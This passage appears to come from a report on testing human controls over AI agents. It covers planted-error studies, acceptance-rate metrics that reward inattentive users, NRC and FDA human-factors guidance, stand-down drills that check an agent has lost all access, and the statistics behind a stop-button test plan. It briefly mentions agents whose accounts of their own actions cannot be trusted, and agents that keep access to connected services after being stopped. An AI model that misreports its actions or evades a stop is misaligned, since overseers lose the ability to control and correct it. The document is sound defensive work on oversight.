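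Because detection rates varied this much between errors, testing with a single planted error can mislead a team. It would report that people catch three-quarters of defects if it chose the refund error, but almost none if it chose the timetable error. Both rates are rough because only twelve people faced each error, but the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (about 43% to 95% for the refund error and 0% to 38% for the timetable error).

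Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But these ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people call themselves thorough whatever they do.

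Participants' activity was also a misleading measure. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test. In 40 they examined a risk that arose from the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those tasks and misread the evidence on the screen in the other five. They fixed it in 26, and fixed two more defects by different routes.

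The refund task shows why so much checking achieved little. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A tester who counts checks will give all three tests equal credit.

Counting keystrokes is a poor way to measure success, because it would have marked the more successful participants as idle. When participants fixed the defect, they spent about 62% of the time not typing, compared with about 43% when they didn't fix it. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate success from failure. Participants also took longer when they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 when they didn't), but they presumably spent some of that time repairing it.

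After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. One said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The improvement is encouraging for training, but feedback makes measurement harder because people who know that someone plants errors start looking for them.

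The extra alertness after a visible failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. A team should therefore recruit testers who know the work as well as the real users do, rather than people who only know agents.

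The study is a limited guide to emergencies. Participants reviewed finished code at their own pace, and one said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. The study also doesn't report how often participants "corrected" code that was already right, which would be the equivalent of a false-stop rate.

### Measures that reward inattention

Acceptance rate is an easy measure to adopt because products usually record what users click. For previews that show a plan before the agent acts, Yocco suggests that users should accept more than 85% of plans without editing them, and that a team should review the model if users choose to handle the task themselves more than 10% of the time.

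The share of plans that users accept is a reasonable measure of how good the agent's plans are, but as a measure of control, it can give careless users higher scores than careful ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans contain a mistake. A user who catches all 20 and accepts the rest scores 80% and misses the target, while a user who accepts every plan without reading it scores 100%. By the same standard, the Claude Code users who often reject plans would look like a problem.

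Yocco also proposes a "calibration score", the correlation between the model's stated confidence and users' acceptance, with a target above 0.8. This measures whether people follow the model's confidence, so the score goes up if the model is confidently wrong and everyone agrees.

The share of actions that users undo is also ambiguous. Yocco would turn off automation for any task where users undo more than 5% of the agent's actions, which is a sensible warning threshold. But a rate near zero may mean that the agent makes few mistakes, that users don't check its actions, or that they can't find the undo button.

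Two of Yocco's other measures are harder to satisfy by clicking without reading. In one, the team hides the preview and, ten seconds later, asks test participants to list the plan's steps. In the other, the team compares the time people spend on the model's low-confidence plans with the time they spend on the rest. Yocco expects a difference of perhaps twelve seconds. Neither measure shows that people catch mistakes. To test that, the team has to know which plans were wrong, and the surest way is to plant the errors itself.

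### From expert review to the simulator

The cheapest test is to have specialists inspect the controls. Molich and Nielsen's participants found fewer than half the serious problems in one small program, so an inspection needs several people and some structure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, the 2012 guide its staff use to judge designs, provides such a structure for control rooms. Designers following it list what a plant's operators need for each task and compare the list with what the control room has. They record a discrepancy if a control is missing, a display is not precise enough for the task, or a control serves no task and so makes the others harder to find. They must also treat each discrepancy as a possible sign of others like it. A team could do the same for an agent's controls, starting with every destructive action the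 agent can take.

Inspection cannot predict everything people will do. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) observes that many errors come to light only when somebody simulates the device's use and watches. It therefore tells manufacturers to decide what to fix by how severe the harm could be, not by how likely the error seems. It calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, so the definition covers failing to press stop as well as pressing the wrong button.

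The FDA's human factors guidance for medical devices separates testing during development, which is used to find weaknesses, from validation at the end, which is used to check whether the finished design is safe to use. A revision in August 2026 aligned the guidance's terms with IEC 62366-1, the international standard for making medical devices usable, and with other standards. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA still expects validation with representative users from each distinct group. For an agent, one group might be people who use a screen reader, and another might be people who see alerts only on a phone.

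A usability test of a stop control needs time pressure and a second task for the participant. Without mentioning that the agent will go wrong, the moderator can ask an office manager to answer customers' emails while the agent works in another window.

A team can test its controls during ordinary work by planting errors, as Anthropic did when it slipped a dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The harness has to make each error harmless whatever the person decides. The errors should vary and be rare enough that people don't spend the day hunting for them. The team should also plant some unusual but correct actions to find out whether people stop the agent whenever something looks odd. The employer should tell staff in advance that it runs these tests and won't use the results in appraisals, for the reasons Mitchell and colleagues give.

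A simulator can include faults that would be too dangerous to plant in real work. Before accepting a control room, NRC staff expect a plant's designers to run realistic scenarios with complete crews, and their rules for a fair test carry over well to agents:

- The people who run the test took no part in the design, though they may work for the same organisation.
- The operators resemble the real ones. They have normal training but no practice on the test scenarios, and nobody picked them for being good.
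- The simulator reproduces the real system's delays and noise, and includes controls that the scenario does not need.
- The scenarios are not mainly easy, familiar or likely to end well. Some involve fatigue, or a sudden rush of signals after a quiet spell.
- The designers decide beforehand which measures settle whether the design passes and which only help to explain what happened.

Test staff also follow scripts when they play people outside the room, because an experienced colleague can give the answer away with a hint. In a test of an agent's controls, one of these roles might be the engineer the shift lead phones.

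Simulated pressure can feel real. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) describes a seven-day NATO exercise in which about 1,800 people defended digital versions of their own countries' systems against hackers while facing a stream of alarming headlines and misinformation. Ireland entered two teams. One lost control of its virtual energy grid for ten or fifteen minutes, and the other never did. Few companies could afford an exercise like this, but adding false reports and worried callers to a small simulation costs very little.

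### Stand-down drills

An hour of discussion can expose gaps in who does what before anyone touches a live system. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investor that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about the failure of a fictional AI system. But people can describe using a control that would fail in practice. SANS, a security training organisation, has useful questions on this, such as whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday, and when an organisation last replaced all its credentials "for real rather than on paper".

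Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" for the real thing. The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. The article would have organisations do this before giving agents any access, and do it with agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what several do together. It gives no detailed procedure, but one could look like this:

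1. Start several agents on harmless work, with sub-agents running and a job scheduled for an hour later.
2. At a moment the staff do not expect, give them a reason to stop the agents with the controls they would normally use.
3. Try every credential the agents had, and confirm that each system refuses it.
4. Read the logs of every system the agents could reach, and keep watching until the scheduled job's time has passed.
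5. Restart the agents, and check that no work has disappeared or happened twice.

Trying every credential matters because halting one machine may not be enough when an agent has access to several connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop raised this concern.

The logs have to come from the receiving systems. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company advises treating an agent's account of itself as "just a claim, not evidence". The co-founder has a commercial interest in companies watching their logs more closely, but the advice fits what happened to Lemkin.

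The results of a drill also go out of date. In their survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen and colleagues note that models, tools and interfaces change after release. A stop control that worked in a March drill may not reach a tool connected in April.

### What 30 clean drills prove

Suppose a team runs 30 drills and the stop works every time. If the control really failed with probability *p*, and the drills were independent, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible, set this equal to 5%:

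(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If a control works in all 30 drills, the team can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 9.5% of the time. A control that fails one time in ten would still get through 30 drills without a failure about 4% of the time. For more than about 20 clean trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit on the failure rate.

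| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure in the 30 drills would raise the limit to about 15%. The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real incidents. Thirty drills on weekday afternoons with the same three engineers reveal very little about how the controls would work on a Sunday night with someone new.

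A large part of a stop is software, and a program can order 299 stops overnight at random moments. Nobody can stage 299 incidents with people in them. It therefore makes sense to test the software hundreds of times and to use exercises with people only to learn whether they notice, what they choose and how long they take.

Repeating a failed test until it passes weakens the result. The acceptance criteria in an NRC table for new control rooms let a design pass either the first time or after its designers have remedied the failures, which is fair if the remedies work. But suppose a stop control works only 70% of the time and must work three times in a row to pass. It has about a 34% chance of passing on a single attempt. If the team makes three attempts, with changes in between that don't help, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 72%. After a failure, the team should run the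 whole test again and report how many attempts it made.

### A test plan for one stop button

Suppose a company sells the payment agent from the earlier examples. The harness holds each payment for ten minutes before it goes to the bank. If a payment looks suspicious, the user gets an alert on their phone and computer with a button labelled "Stop the invoice agent".

The company recruits 60 people who pay invoices at work. They get the same short introduction as a new customer and no warning about faults. Each answers emails and phone calls while the agent makes six sets of payments from a test account. One set contains a wrong payment, at a different point for different people. Ten people face each of six kinds of fault, including a misplaced decimal point, a second payment of the same invoice and a supplier's changed bank details. The other five sets are correct, though some include an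 unusually large payment.

| What the company tests | How | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and stopping in time | 60 people, one wrong payment each | At least 54 stop it within ten minutes, including at least 7 of the 10 who face each kind of fault |
| Choosing rightly | Everyone then sees a stopped run with ten payments still at the bank | At least 54 contact the bank before paying anyone again |
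| Taking effect everywhere | 299 automatic stops, with sub-agents, queued payments and retries under way | The test bank receives no new payment more than two seconds after any stop order |
| Needless stops | 300 correct sets of payments | People stop no more than 15 |
| Live drills | Four a year without notice, at least one outside office hours | Someone stops the agent within ten minutes, and every credential then fails |

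Under the NRC's guide, a pass mark can be based on an engineering requirement, a comparison with one system already judged acceptable, a comparison with many earlier systems, or expert judgement. The ten-minute pass mark is based on a requirement, because the harness holds a payment for that long. The other marks are judgements, which the company should write down before the test so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

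The pass mark of 54 out of 60 participants is 90%, but a pass is good evidence only that the true rate is above 80%. If only 80% of such users could stop a wrong payment in time, a group of 60 would reach 54 about 3% of the time. Each kind of fault has its own pass mark so that good results on five easy faults can't hide one that nobody notices. Fifteen needless stops in 300 runs is 5%. At that rate, a customer whose agent runs four times a week would stop it needlessly about once every five weeks.

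The company also records how long each person takes to open the alert, understand it and press the button. It uses these times to work out what to repair if the control fails, not to judge whether it passes.

Screen-reader users take the same test as a separate group, because averaging everyone together would hide their results. In a group of 30, 28 would have to succeed to support the same claim of a success rate above 80%. A design that works for 90% of these users would fail that test more often than not, so the company needs a larger group or a design that works for more than 90% of them.

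After any failure, the team fixes the problem and repeats the whole test with new people. It also retests the automatic stops whenever the model, the harness or the connection to the bank changes, and repeats the tests with people whenever the alert or the screen changes. A smaller company that can't find 60 participants can still test 20 and publish the conclusion that sample supports: if all 20 stopped the payment in time, at least 86% of similar users probably would too.
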